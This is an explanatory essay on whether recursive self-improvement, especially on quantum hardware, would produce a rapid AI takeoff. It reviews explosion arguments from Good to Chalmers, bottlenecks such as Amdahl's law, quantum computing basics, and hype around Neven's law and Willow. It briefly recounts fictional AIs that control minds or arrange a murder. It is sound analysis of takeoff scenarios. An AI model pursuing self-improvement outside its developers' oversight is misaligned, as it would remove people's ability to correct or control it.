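# Recursive self-improvement on quantum hardware: would it lead to a rapid AI takeoff?

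## What are recursive self-improvement, rapid takeoff and quantum computing?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps develop better AI, which then helps more. One possible result is a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in months or less rather than decades. Quantum computing is calculation that relies on quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light. RSI and quantum computing have separate histories and neither depends on the other, though popular accounts often put the self-improving machine on a quantum computer. The AI systems that help with AI research today run on classical computers, which include all ordinary digital machines and graphics chips.

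### One trip round the loop

A present-day AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, which a program called the training code adjusts until the model does well on the examples it receives. Suppose engineers give a model the code that trained it and ask for a faster version, and the model finds a way to do the same training with half the computation. The engineers use the saved computation for a longer training run, which produces a model that is better at programming, among other things. When they give this new model the code, it finds a saving that its predecessor missed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time that one such cycle takes the generation time.

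Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, describes a small-scale version of the first half of this loop. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Business Standard explained in June 2026 that the loop closes when AI-written code enters the systems that engineers use to train and evaluate later models. Anthropic's exercise does not close the loop by itself, because the small system is not the next Claude.

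In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the system that improves can be more like a laboratory than a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the improver as an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats RSI as a property of a whole research system.

Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on the company's research agenda and used the term for AI that only helps speed up AI research. In its loosest sense, RSI could mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues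 (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this would cover almost every technology in human history.

Ord's usage is the most practical. It covers AI development at every level of automation, from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it. Anthropic's history suggests why a wide definition helps. Its engineers wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, then let coding agents edit whole files, and now have agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It would be hard to name the month when the loop began. The case in which no human contributes can be called full automation.

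### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's seed

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good welcomed the prospect, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

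Good describes machines that design better machines and predicts that the process would run away. A reader can accept the description and still ask how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to build.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear, but credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it from 2001 and think it plausible that he coined it. Yudkowsky (2002) used it in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* to propose what he named seed AI, "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The AI would start out weak, so human programmers would do most of the early work. It would take over parts of its own design as it became able to understand them.

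Yudkowsky also distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the results accumulate but the improver stays the same. Human culture is an example, since its growth has accelerated because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, while human brains have stayed about the same. In strong self-improvement, the results also make the improver more intelligent. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, is not an example of strong self-improvement because it applies a fixed set of tricks and can make no further improvements once it has used them all. A seed AI that became a better programmer would find improvements that it could not find before.

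### What can improve

An AI can contribute to better AI through three routes: better algorithms, better chips, and more running copies of itself.

Algorithms are the methods a computer uses to train or run a model. Researchers usually measure progress in them by how much computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

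Chips improve when designers get more computation per dollar or per watt. This is slower than improving the training code, because a new chip has to go through a design cycle, which Business Standard puts at one to two years, and then be manufactured. A change to the code can take effect in the next training run.

Copies are what most distinguish AI from human researchers. A university that wants another physicist has to wait for somebody to train one, whereas a company that has one capable AI model can start another copy wherever it has a free chip. Cheaper algorithms have the same effect as more chips here. If each copy needs half the computation, the same building holds twice as many. Ord writes the total amount of AI labour as a product,

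*L = C × A*,

where *C* is the computation available for research and *A* is the efficiency with which the AI uses it. He adds a caution that is easy to lose in the algebra: a rise in *L* means more work, and not necessarily smarter workers. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may still lack the idea that one good researcher would have had.

The same multiplication gives a common measure called effective compute, which is the quantity of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), estimates the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. Computation per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency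 about threefold. Together these give growth of 11.25-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. It cautions that each figure is uncertain and that the true total could be considerably larger or smaller. Most of that decade had passed before AI did much AI research, so fast growth in effective compute is not in itself a sign of RSI.

### Three outcomes, and the meaning of takeoff

Suppose that software efficiency would double every year without help from AI, and that AI then begins to help. The following invented figures illustrate three possible outcomes. In a one-off speed-up, AI tools deliver one extra doubling in the first year, and then the old pace returns. With steady faster growth, efficiency doubles every six months once AI begins to help. With a rising growth rate, efficiency doubles twice in the first year, three times in the second, four times in the third and five times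 in the fourth.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| One-off speed-up | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Steady faster growth | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Rising growth rate | 1 | 4 | 32 | 512 | 16,384 |

All three count as RSI in Ord's wide sense, and in each, efficiency is four times its starting level at the end of the first year. An observer who sees AI speed up AI research for a year therefore knows that the loop exists but can't yet tell which row describes it.

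"Intelligence explosion" belongs in the last row, though published definitions vary widely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a definition that requires only exponential growth in capabilities, with each generation of AI building the next one faster and better. This is a weak requirement, because effective compute has already grown exponentially for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Such a curve can be a useful model over part of its length, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become infinite. The workable definition lies between these two: an intelligence explosion is a period in which RSI makes AI capabilities grow at a rising rate, however long that lasts.

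A takeoff is rapid if AI goes from human-level ability to superintelligence in months or less, and slow if this takes decades. Genewein and colleagues give usable definitions of both levels. A human-level system performs at least as well as the median person on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, while a superintelligent system outperforms groups of thousands of human experts who work together for years.

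An explosion and a rapid takeoff can each happen without the other, although people often use the terms interchangeably. If the crossing needed a thousandfold increase in effective compute (nobody knows the real figure), growth of tenfold a year would take three years, and doubling every month would take ten months. The monthly doubling would be a rapid takeoff without an explosion, because its growth rate is constant. A growth rate that rose slowly from a low base would meet the definition of an explosion but could still take thirty years. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) arranges the older terms in a chain, with RSI as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and a "singularity" as the supposed end state. The speed of takeoff is a separate matter of how long the process lasts.

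### What a quantum computer does

A classical computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which also give either 0 or 1 when read. Before the reading, a qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for each result. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability of the corresponding result, so a qubit with an amplitude of about 0.71 for each result gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

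A qubit differs from a coin because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so they can cancel. Suppose a qubit is certain to read 0. A standard operation called the Hadamard gate gives it equal amplitudes for 0 and 1, so reading it now would be like tossing a fair coin. If the same gate is applied again before the qubit is read, there are two routes to each result. The routes to 1 have amplitudes of one half and minus one half, which sum to zero. The routes to 0 have amplitudes of one half each, which sum to one, so the qubit is certain to read 0. A second coin toss cannot undo the randomness of the first in this way. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it.

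Several qubits together have an amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Two qubits have four amplitudes, three have eight, and each further qubit doubles the number. Google's Sycamore chip, used in a well-known 2019 experiment, had 53 qubits and therefore about nine million billion amplitudes. The popular belief that a quantum computer tries every answer at once and picks the best comes from numbers like this.

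Measuring the qubits returns a single string of bits, and the other amplitudes are lost. In *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) describes an experiment by a Google team. The team set all 53 qubits to 0, applied a random sequence of gates and then measured the qubits, which gave them one string of 53 bits. To check that interference had shaped the results, they repeated the process many times with the same gates and collected a long list of strings. They then used a large classical computer to calculate how probable each string on the list should have been, and found that these probabilities were often higher than the average over all possible strings.

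The same limit applies to a search for a right answer. If a machine spreads its amplitude evenly over a million candidates and then measures, it returns one of them at random, and a classical computer can guess just as well. Aaronson calls the idea that a quantum computer simply tries every answer "pixie dust". The designer of a useful quantum algorithm has to arrange the interference so that the routes to wrong answers largely cancel and the routes to the right one reinforce each other, without knowing in advance which answer is right. Some problems have a structure that makes this possible. Aaronson's examples of very large gains include factoring whole numbers and simulating quantum physics and chemistry, and he describes the full list as smaller and more specialised than many people would like.

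A quantum computer is therefore a different kind of machine, not a faster version of an ordinary one. A faster classical chip speeds up nearly every program, but a quantum computer helps only where somebody has found an algorithm that uses interference to reach the answer in fewer steps. It could in principle run a word processor, but it would need at least as many steps as a laptop does.

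## Why would a self-improving program on fast hardware seem bound to run away?

The best-known argument for a runaway loop requires only ordinary chips that keep getting faster, not a quantum computer. For decades, human engineers doubled computer speed at regular intervals. If AIs took over that work and ran on the chips they designed, each doubling would also speed up the AIs.

### Two years, then one, then six months

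Yudkowsky made the argument in a few lines of his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes at length in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Computing speed doubles every two years. Because engineers do the doubling, Yudkowsky restates the trend as one doubling for every two years of work. If AI programs do the work instead, the trend becomes one doubling for every two subjective years, meaning two years as the worker experiences them. A program running at double speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

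Suppose that human-level AI researchers start work today. Their first doubling takes two years. They move onto the new chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total wait is

*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.*

The sum never passes four because each wait uses only half of the time left. After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at first, and about 34 hours remain. After twenty they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. The machines reach every finite speed, however large, before the four-year mark. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and growth towards one is singular growth.

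The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reports in *The Singularity* that Yudkowsky's essay predicted a singularity by 2021, but that its web page later carried the label "obsolete" and Yudkowsky stopped endorsing the date and the argument from hardware trends.

Chalmers and Ord both trace the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The equations that Solomonoff (1985) published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* describe a slightly different process, in which researchers become more numerous and nobody thinks faster. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, with the human community counting as 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Somebody spends a fixed amount *R* each year on machines that can do research. Then

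*dc/dt = Rx* and *d(ln x)/dt = Ac*.

In the equation for *c*, each year's budget adds researchers, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the equation for *x*, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff sets *A* at 0.1733 so that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years, which means a community twice as large would halve it every two years.

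For any positive budget, *c* becomes infinite at a finite date. If one year's spending at the starting price could buy the equivalent of the whole human community, Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the budget it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, which helps explain why the equations can make the outcome look inevitable.

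Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this one usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was the steady fall in computing costs. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and nobody could guarantee another. He forecast instead that the research community would be at least 100 times as large after about eleven years.

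Chalmers calls Solomonoff's version a "population explosion". Adding researchers helps less than speeding them up when a project's steps must be done in order. Extra researchers cannot start the tenth step until somebody finishes the ninth, but a faster researcher can finish every step sooner. Solomonoff thought a single large machine would partly escape this problem. Its parts could share ideas in full detail, so he expected that multiplying its capacity by *n* would multiply its output by much more than *n*.

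In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) reached the same result with a simpler model. He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computer speed, *V*, by a constant factor, so that *V = exp(W)*. When humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as it had in the past. When computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the solution is *V = −1/t*, where *t* is negative and rises to zero, at which point speed becomes infinite. Speed is ¼ four years before that point, ½ two years before and 1 one year before, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series.

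The waits between generations can add up to a finite total even if speed does not double each time. Ord recounts Moravec's finding that it is enough for the *n*th generation of machines to be *n*² times as fast as the first, because the waits then shrink as 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, restated the result as a growth equation and wrote that he was surprised by how little it took to produce a singularity.

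All these versions assume that knowledge keeps growing in proportion to computing power. The software developer Hal Finney objected to this assumption in a November 1999 message, which the economist Robin Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec*. Finney expected diminishing returns, and further losses from the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers and people.

### Chalmers's three premises

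Chalmers separates the speed explosion, in which machines get faster without limit, from the intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. His main argument concerns intelligence, and it has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
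3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. All three include the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of desire to build such systems, or active prevention. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each "soon", though he thinks "soon" could also reasonably mean years.

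Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise, which says that AI will reach human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. This premise has become less controversial since 2010. Genewein and colleagues describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

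How easily engineers could make a human-level AI more intelligent depends on how they built it. If they used a learning algorithm, they could probably improve the algorithm or train it for longer. A brain emulation would be harder to improve, because making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the original brain.

Amplification is a stricter form of Good's argument. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the total gain after 49 generations is more than a hundredfold. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%. The outcome therefore depends on the returns, and Chalmers names diminishing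 returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He is optimistic because small differences in ability can have large effects on design. For example, Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average one, but he helped to design the computer.

Speed is only a secondary part of this argument. Chalmers uses it to defend the word "soon", since the later machines would run on much faster hardware than a brain. He also describes a combined speed and intelligence explosion, in which each generation takes two subjective years to produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years.

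The combination is less plausible than it sounds. A hundredfold gain in intelligence still takes 49 generations, and by then the machine would be about 560 trillion times as fast as the first. The last generation would have less than a quarter of a microsecond to design its successor and have it built. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an indefinite series, but thinks speed and intelligence could both go far beyond the human range before reaching a physical limit.

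### Would a faster AI be a more intelligent one?

Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. Hutter asks whether speed and intelligence can be separated so neatly. If two programs give identical answers to every question but one answers sooner, is the faster one more intelligent?

Hutter's examples suggest that whether faster hardware makes a program perform better depends on the problem. In noughts and crosses, a simple program already plays perfectly, so a machine a million times as fast plays no better. In chess, a program could in principle play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, but no real computer can finish that search, so a faster machine searches further and finds better moves. Many AI methods also improve with more computation, although Hutter notes that on complicated learning problems they tend to level off before reaching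 the best possible answer. He also points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs and do not merely think faster.

Chess also shows how hard it is to measure the gains from speed. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, published a chart of computer chess ratings from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Ord points out that the rating scale is logarithmic, so the chart is weaker evidence than it looks that exponential inputs give only linear progress. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Progress was therefore linear in rating points but exponential in odds, and the data don't show which is the right measure of intelligence.

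Whether any single system exceeds human level may matter less for the speed of a takeoff than it seems. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence. That seems right if superintelligence means outperforming thousands of experts who work together for years, because both speed and numbers help meet that standard. It is less clear that such systems could solve problems that need an idea no human-level researcher would ever have.

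Hutter also concludes that there could be an explosion of speed without anybody, inside or outside, observing an explosion of intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, with humans watching from outside. If a speed-up affects the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants feel no change. If they have a window onto the physical world, they see it slow down and almost stop. The humans see the virtual world speed up. For a while they can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, but eventually the recording equipment cannot keep up. The activity might even look like random noise, because perfectly compressed data has no visible pattern.

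An AI laboratory has more contact with the outside world than Hutter's virtual society does, because its researchers need results from physical experiments and chips from factories. To a researcher who thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, a one-day experiment seems to last almost three years. Hutter writes that any agent that speeds up while its environment does not can think more about each observation, but gets fewer observations per hour of its own time.

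### The steps that stay slow

The weak point in Yudkowsky's rewording is that the "two years of work" between doublings included more than thinking. Hutter notes that machines in factories still have to make the new computers, however good the blueprints are. A program that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish its blueprint much earlier but would still have to wait for the factory to build the computer.

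A rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

times as fast. Suppose that thinking and calculation take up 80% of a two-year cycle, which is about 19 months, while experiments and manufacturing take the remaining five. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, it shrinks from 19 months to about 14 hours. The five months remain, so the cycle is only about five times shorter. Infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that, because the limit is exactly five.

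Under the same assumption, each wait in the four-year series has a fixed part of 0.4 years, and only the other 1.6 years halve with each doubling of speed. The waits are then 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 years and so on, and they never fall below 0.4 years.

| Doublings completed | Speed | Years needed if the whole cycle speeds up | Years needed if a fifth of the first cycle stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
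| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 4 | 7.2 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 4 | 11.2 |

The singularity disappears, as Ord shows it does under any fixed minimum cycle length. Growth is still very fast, with speed eventually doubling about every five months. The slow steps also don't rule out a rapid takeoff, because the takeoff's pace depends on how long the first cycle takes. If that cycle took two months instead of two years, every figure in the table would be twelve times smaller, and a thousandfold speed-up would take about seven months even with the fixed fifth.

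The 80% figure is invented, and the true share must vary with the kind of improvement. Even new training code, which needs no factory, has to be tested on computers that other work could have used.

Yudkowsky raised the same problem in a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much the development of the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from ten years in the future. He thought it would be very wrong to predict that the older computers would return progress to roughly its 1998 level. The thought experiment gives reason to doubt that chip progress simply follows the speed of the designers' computers. It is weaker evidence about AIs that do research, because faster computers would not change the engineers' brains, but faster chips would speed up an AI's thinking as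 well as its tools.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's reply

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel give the most direct defence of the intelligence explosion against such bottlenecks. They start from an AI that understands its own design well enough to work in an AI laboratory, and ask what could stop it from reaching 100 to 1,000 times human level. At 1,000 times, if all the gain were in speed of thought, an AI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They take most of their objections from a list by the futurist Anders Sandberg: economic growth and investment, slow experiments, complex software, scarce hardware, limited bandwidth and the speed of light. They add the possibility that human-level intelligence needs a quantum computer, but they see no evidence for this and think it would only cause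 a delay.

Some of the replies are convincing. Governments and companies would almost certainly fund a working human-level AI. The speed of light is unlikely to be a constraint at first, because brain cells exchange signals about once every millisecond and electronics can do so at least 1,000 times as often.

Loosemore and Goertzel accept that scarce hardware would slow the early stages of a takeoff. If the first self-improving AI needed a world-class supercomputer, its owners could perhaps build hundreds of copies with a massive effort, but not a million within a couple of years. They suggest that the first doubling of intelligence might take five years on rare hardware, or two months on ordinary machines.

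The objection closest to Amdahl's point is that slow experiments would limit the pace of research. Loosemore and Goertzel compare such experiments to pregnancy, which nine women cannot complete in one month. They answer that a more intelligent experimenter might not need the slow experiment. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, it might get the same information from a clever test on a tiny sample. They also say that companies now complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of scientists and reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same time.

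The argument from scarce scientists shows that more or faster thinking would help today, which Amdahl's law also predicts. In the example above, doubling the speed of thought shortens the cycle by 40%, so a laboratory would gladly pay for it. But the laboratory would still reach the fivefold limit later unless the AI also shortened the experiments and the manufacturing. For the whole cycle to run 1,000 times as fast, those steps would have to run at least 200 times as fast, even if the thinking took no time. The crystal example shows how this might happen in one case. Loosemore and Goertzel give no reason to expect it in every case, and they acknowledge significant uncertainty here.

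Considering the bottlenecks one at a time also hides how much the replies depend on each other. Loosemore and Goertzel say that if the software proves too complex to improve, the AI can develop faster hardware instead. But new hardware requires the most laboratory work and factory time, so this reply works only if the reply about slow experiments also works.

Their conclusion is also weaker than that of the four-year series. They would count a rise to 1,000 times human level as an explosion even if it took a century, so a reader could accept all seven replies and still not expect a rapid takeoff.

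## Why is the self-improving machine so often pictured as a quantum computer?

The picture of the self-improving machine as a quantum computer comes from fiction, simplified explanations of quantum computing, statements by a company that builds quantum computers, and a theory that human minds depend on quantum physics. None of the classic arguments for runaway self-improvement depends on a quantum computer.

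### A film and a novel

In the film *Transcendence* (2014), the wife of a dying AI researcher, Will Caster, uploads his mind to the quantum computer their project built. The uploaded Caster asks for an internet connection so that he can become more capable. Over the next two years, he makes great advances in medicine, energy and nanotechnology from a remote desert town, and he learns to control people's minds from a distance. The film therefore combines a self-improving machine, a rapid rise and quantum hardware. But Caster's growth begins with the internet connection, and the plot would work just as well with a large classical supercomputer.

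Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017) pairs a dangerous AI with a quantum computer, but it has no self-improvement loop. The AI, Winston, was built by a billionaire named Edmond Kirsch. The heroes trace Winston to a supercomputing centre in Barcelona, where they find a machine that Kirsch called the "Quantum Cube". Kirsch had used the machine to simulate a famous experiment on the chemical origin of life and to run the simulation far into the future. Winston arranges Kirsch's murder and later deletes itself without designing a successor.

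These two stories show that by 2014 a studio could put a superhuman mind on a quantum computer in a film with a budget of at least $100 million and expect the audience to accept it. Two stories are not enough to tell how many people got the idea from fiction.

### Computing in parallel universes

The popular belief that a quantum computer tries all answers at once comes from a more respectable idea, the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own universe. According to the National Academies' *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004), this view helped the physicist David Deutsch reach the 1985 insight that made quantum computing possible. The book also says it is hugely controversial whether working quantum computers would prove that the other universes exist.

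In *The Ultimate Computer* (Project Syndicate, 2002), Deutsch told a general audience that a quantum computer performs vast numbers of computations in different universes and then shares the results through interference. He added that, because the universes can share results only this way, the equations drastically limit the kinds of task a quantum computer can speed up. At the time, researchers knew only a handful of potentially useful quantum algorithms.

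People tend to drop the restriction when they retell the idea. The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI Founder Wants to Tap The Multiverse For Computational Power* (2024) covers a talk by Hartmut Neven, who founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. Neven said that quantum computing "can be seen as farming out computations to parallel universes".

A quantum computer can test many candidate programs in superposition, but without suitable interference, reading the qubits returns one random candidate. If it could return the best one instead, self-improvement would look easy. Suppose an AI is searching for the best successor that fits into a program of 1,000 bits. There are about 10³⁰¹ such programs, far too many for any classical computer to test. With 1,000 qubits for the program and some more for the testing, this machine could test them all together, keep the best and repeat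 the process with longer programs.

### Neven's law

Neven also supplied the most quoted growth rate. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019), in December 2018 Google's researchers could reproduce a calculation from their best quantum chip on an ordinary laptop. In January they needed a powerful desktop computer to match an improved chip on the same test. By February they were asking for time on Google's server network and running jobs on a million processors. Neven concluded that quantum computers were gaining on classical ones at a "doubly exponential" rate. With such growth, he said, "it looks like nothing is happening, nothing is happening, and then whoops," and the world is suddenly different.

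In doubly exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and 2¹⁶. Neven got this by combining two exponentials. A classical computer that simulates a quantum chip directly has to track every amplitude, and each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Neven added that the chips were also improving exponentially, mainly because lower error rates allowed engineers to build larger ones. The following invented example starts with ten qubits and doubles the number every year.

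| Year | Qubits | Amplitudes in a direct classical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 2 | 40 | about 1 trillion |
| 3 | 80 | about 1 trillion trillion |

In three years the chip grows eightfold, while the simulation grows by a factor of about a billion trillion. The last column measures how hard the chip is to simulate, not how much useful work it does. For example, nobody can use a grain of salt to train an AI, even though no supercomputer on Earth could exactly simulate its quantum state.

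In *Quanta of Solace*, Aaronson states the law more narrowly, as the claim that the difficulty of simulating the best quantum computer on a *fixed* classical computer grows doubly exponentially. But classical machines and algorithms also improve, and the computer scientist Andrew Childs told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to call the trend doubly exponential once those improvements were included. Quantum Pundit's *On The Dowling-"Neven" Law* (2019) calls the narrower form in some sense trivial, and Aaronson mentions that the physicist Jonathan Dowling had expressed the same idea years before.

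Within weeks, Robert Adler connected Neven's law to runaway AI. Adler wrote on the blog Zero Spin Zone (31 July 2019) that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was "so yesterday" and that Neven's law had replaced it. Adler then recalled the warnings about an AI that builds a more intelligent AI, and objected that they "didn't take into account quantum AI". If the exponential growth of classical AI is a threat, Adler asked, what about the doubly exponential growth of quantum AI?

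The question equates how hard a chip is to simulate with how capable an AI running on it would be. It also adds a feedback loop that is not part of Neven's law. Human engineers made the improvements Neven described, and their chips could have followed the same curve even if nobody had invented AI.

Even a computer whose speed really grew doubly exponentially would never reach a singularity, unlike the one in Yudkowsky's four-year series. If it had completed two doublings after one year, four after two and eight after three, it would reach its thousandth doubling in about ten years and its millionth in about twenty. That growth is faster than exponential, but the speed is still finite at every date.

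### The Willow announcement

Google unveiled a 105-qubit chip called Willow on 9 December 2024. In *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip*, Neven wrote that the chip had finished a benchmark in under five minutes that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10 septillion (10²⁵) years. He added that this "lends credence to the notion that quantum computation occurs in many parallel universes". He also returned to the growth law, writing that quantum processors were pulling away from classical ones "at a double exponential rate".

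Fortune covered the news the same day in *Elon Musk is wowed by Google's new quantum chip* (Smith, 2024). Two of Neven's colleagues, Megrant and Chen (2024), wrote more cautiously in *Go inside the Google Quantum AI lab* that Willow could process "certain computations" faster than supercomputers could.

The 10²⁵ years describe one task and do not measure the chip's general speed. The task was random circuit sampling, the kind of test that Google's Sycamore chip ran in 2019. Google uses it because it is exceptionally hard for classical computers, and Neven acknowledges in the announcement that it has no known practical application. The figure is also weak evidence for parallel universes, because physicists who believe in only one universe can use the same equations and predict the same results.

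In the announcement, Neven explains the move from AI to quantum computing by saying that advanced AI will benefit greatly from access to quantum computers. Neven expects them to collect training data that classical machines cannot obtain, train "certain learning architectures" and model systems in which quantum effects matter, but does not predict a self-improving AI. Willow's results concern error correction and random circuit sampling, so they do not test whether quantum computers will help AI in these ways.

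The parallel-universes talk, the growth law and the Willow announcement all come from one optimistic expert, who leads a laboratory that needs money and attention. Together they provide weaker support than claims from three independent experts would.

### Quantum computing plus agents

More recent commentary adds AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Koetsier (2026), in *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?*, asks whether the combination could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Koetsier's guest Mykola Maksymenko, a co-founder of the quantum software company Haiqu, describes the combination as "in some sense, self-accelerating".

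Maksymenko's main example is an experiment in which another group loaded a genome onto a quantum computer. That project took about three years. Maksymenko reproduced the result in a couple of days with Haiqu's agents, although genomics was not his field. The agents worked out from the announcement which algorithms the group had probably used, then ran their own version on quantum hardware.

Reproducing a result is much easier than getting it first, because the second team knows it can be done. But even if the saving is real, it only shows AI speeding up work on quantum computers. A self-improvement loop would also need quantum computers to speed up AI, and the example doesn't show that. Maksymenko himself says today's quantum machines are level with the biggest classical computers or slightly behind them.

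*Quantum Event Horizon*, an essay posted on the European Commission's Futurium forum, goes further. Its premise is that many experts think AGI will require combining AI with quantum computing, and it forecasts agents with both classical and quantum abilities within three to five years. The essay does not name these experts where it makes the claim. It later discusses Geoffrey Hinton, Eric Schmidt and Demis Hassabis, but for their views on safety and international competition.

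The essay also proposes "quantum-resistant" rules for such agents, in case a quantum AI finds loopholes in ordinary ones. Quantum computers threaten some widely used encryption because it depends on mathematical problems whose structure a quantum algorithm can exploit. Ethical rules have no obvious structure of that kind, so the proposal makes sense only if quantum hardware is good at searching through almost anything. That assumption is another form of the belief that quantum computers try all answers at once.

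### Do minds need quantum physics?

A more serious reason to put an artificial mind on a quantum computer is that the brain may be one. The best-known version of this view is the mathematician Roger Penrose's. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) summarises his reasoning. Penrose took Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to show that human understanding cannot be a computation. Classical physics seemed to allow only computable processes, so he looked to quantum physics, and in particular to the collapse of a superposition (a state with amplitudes for several possibilities at once) to a single possibility. He proposed that gravity causes this collapse.

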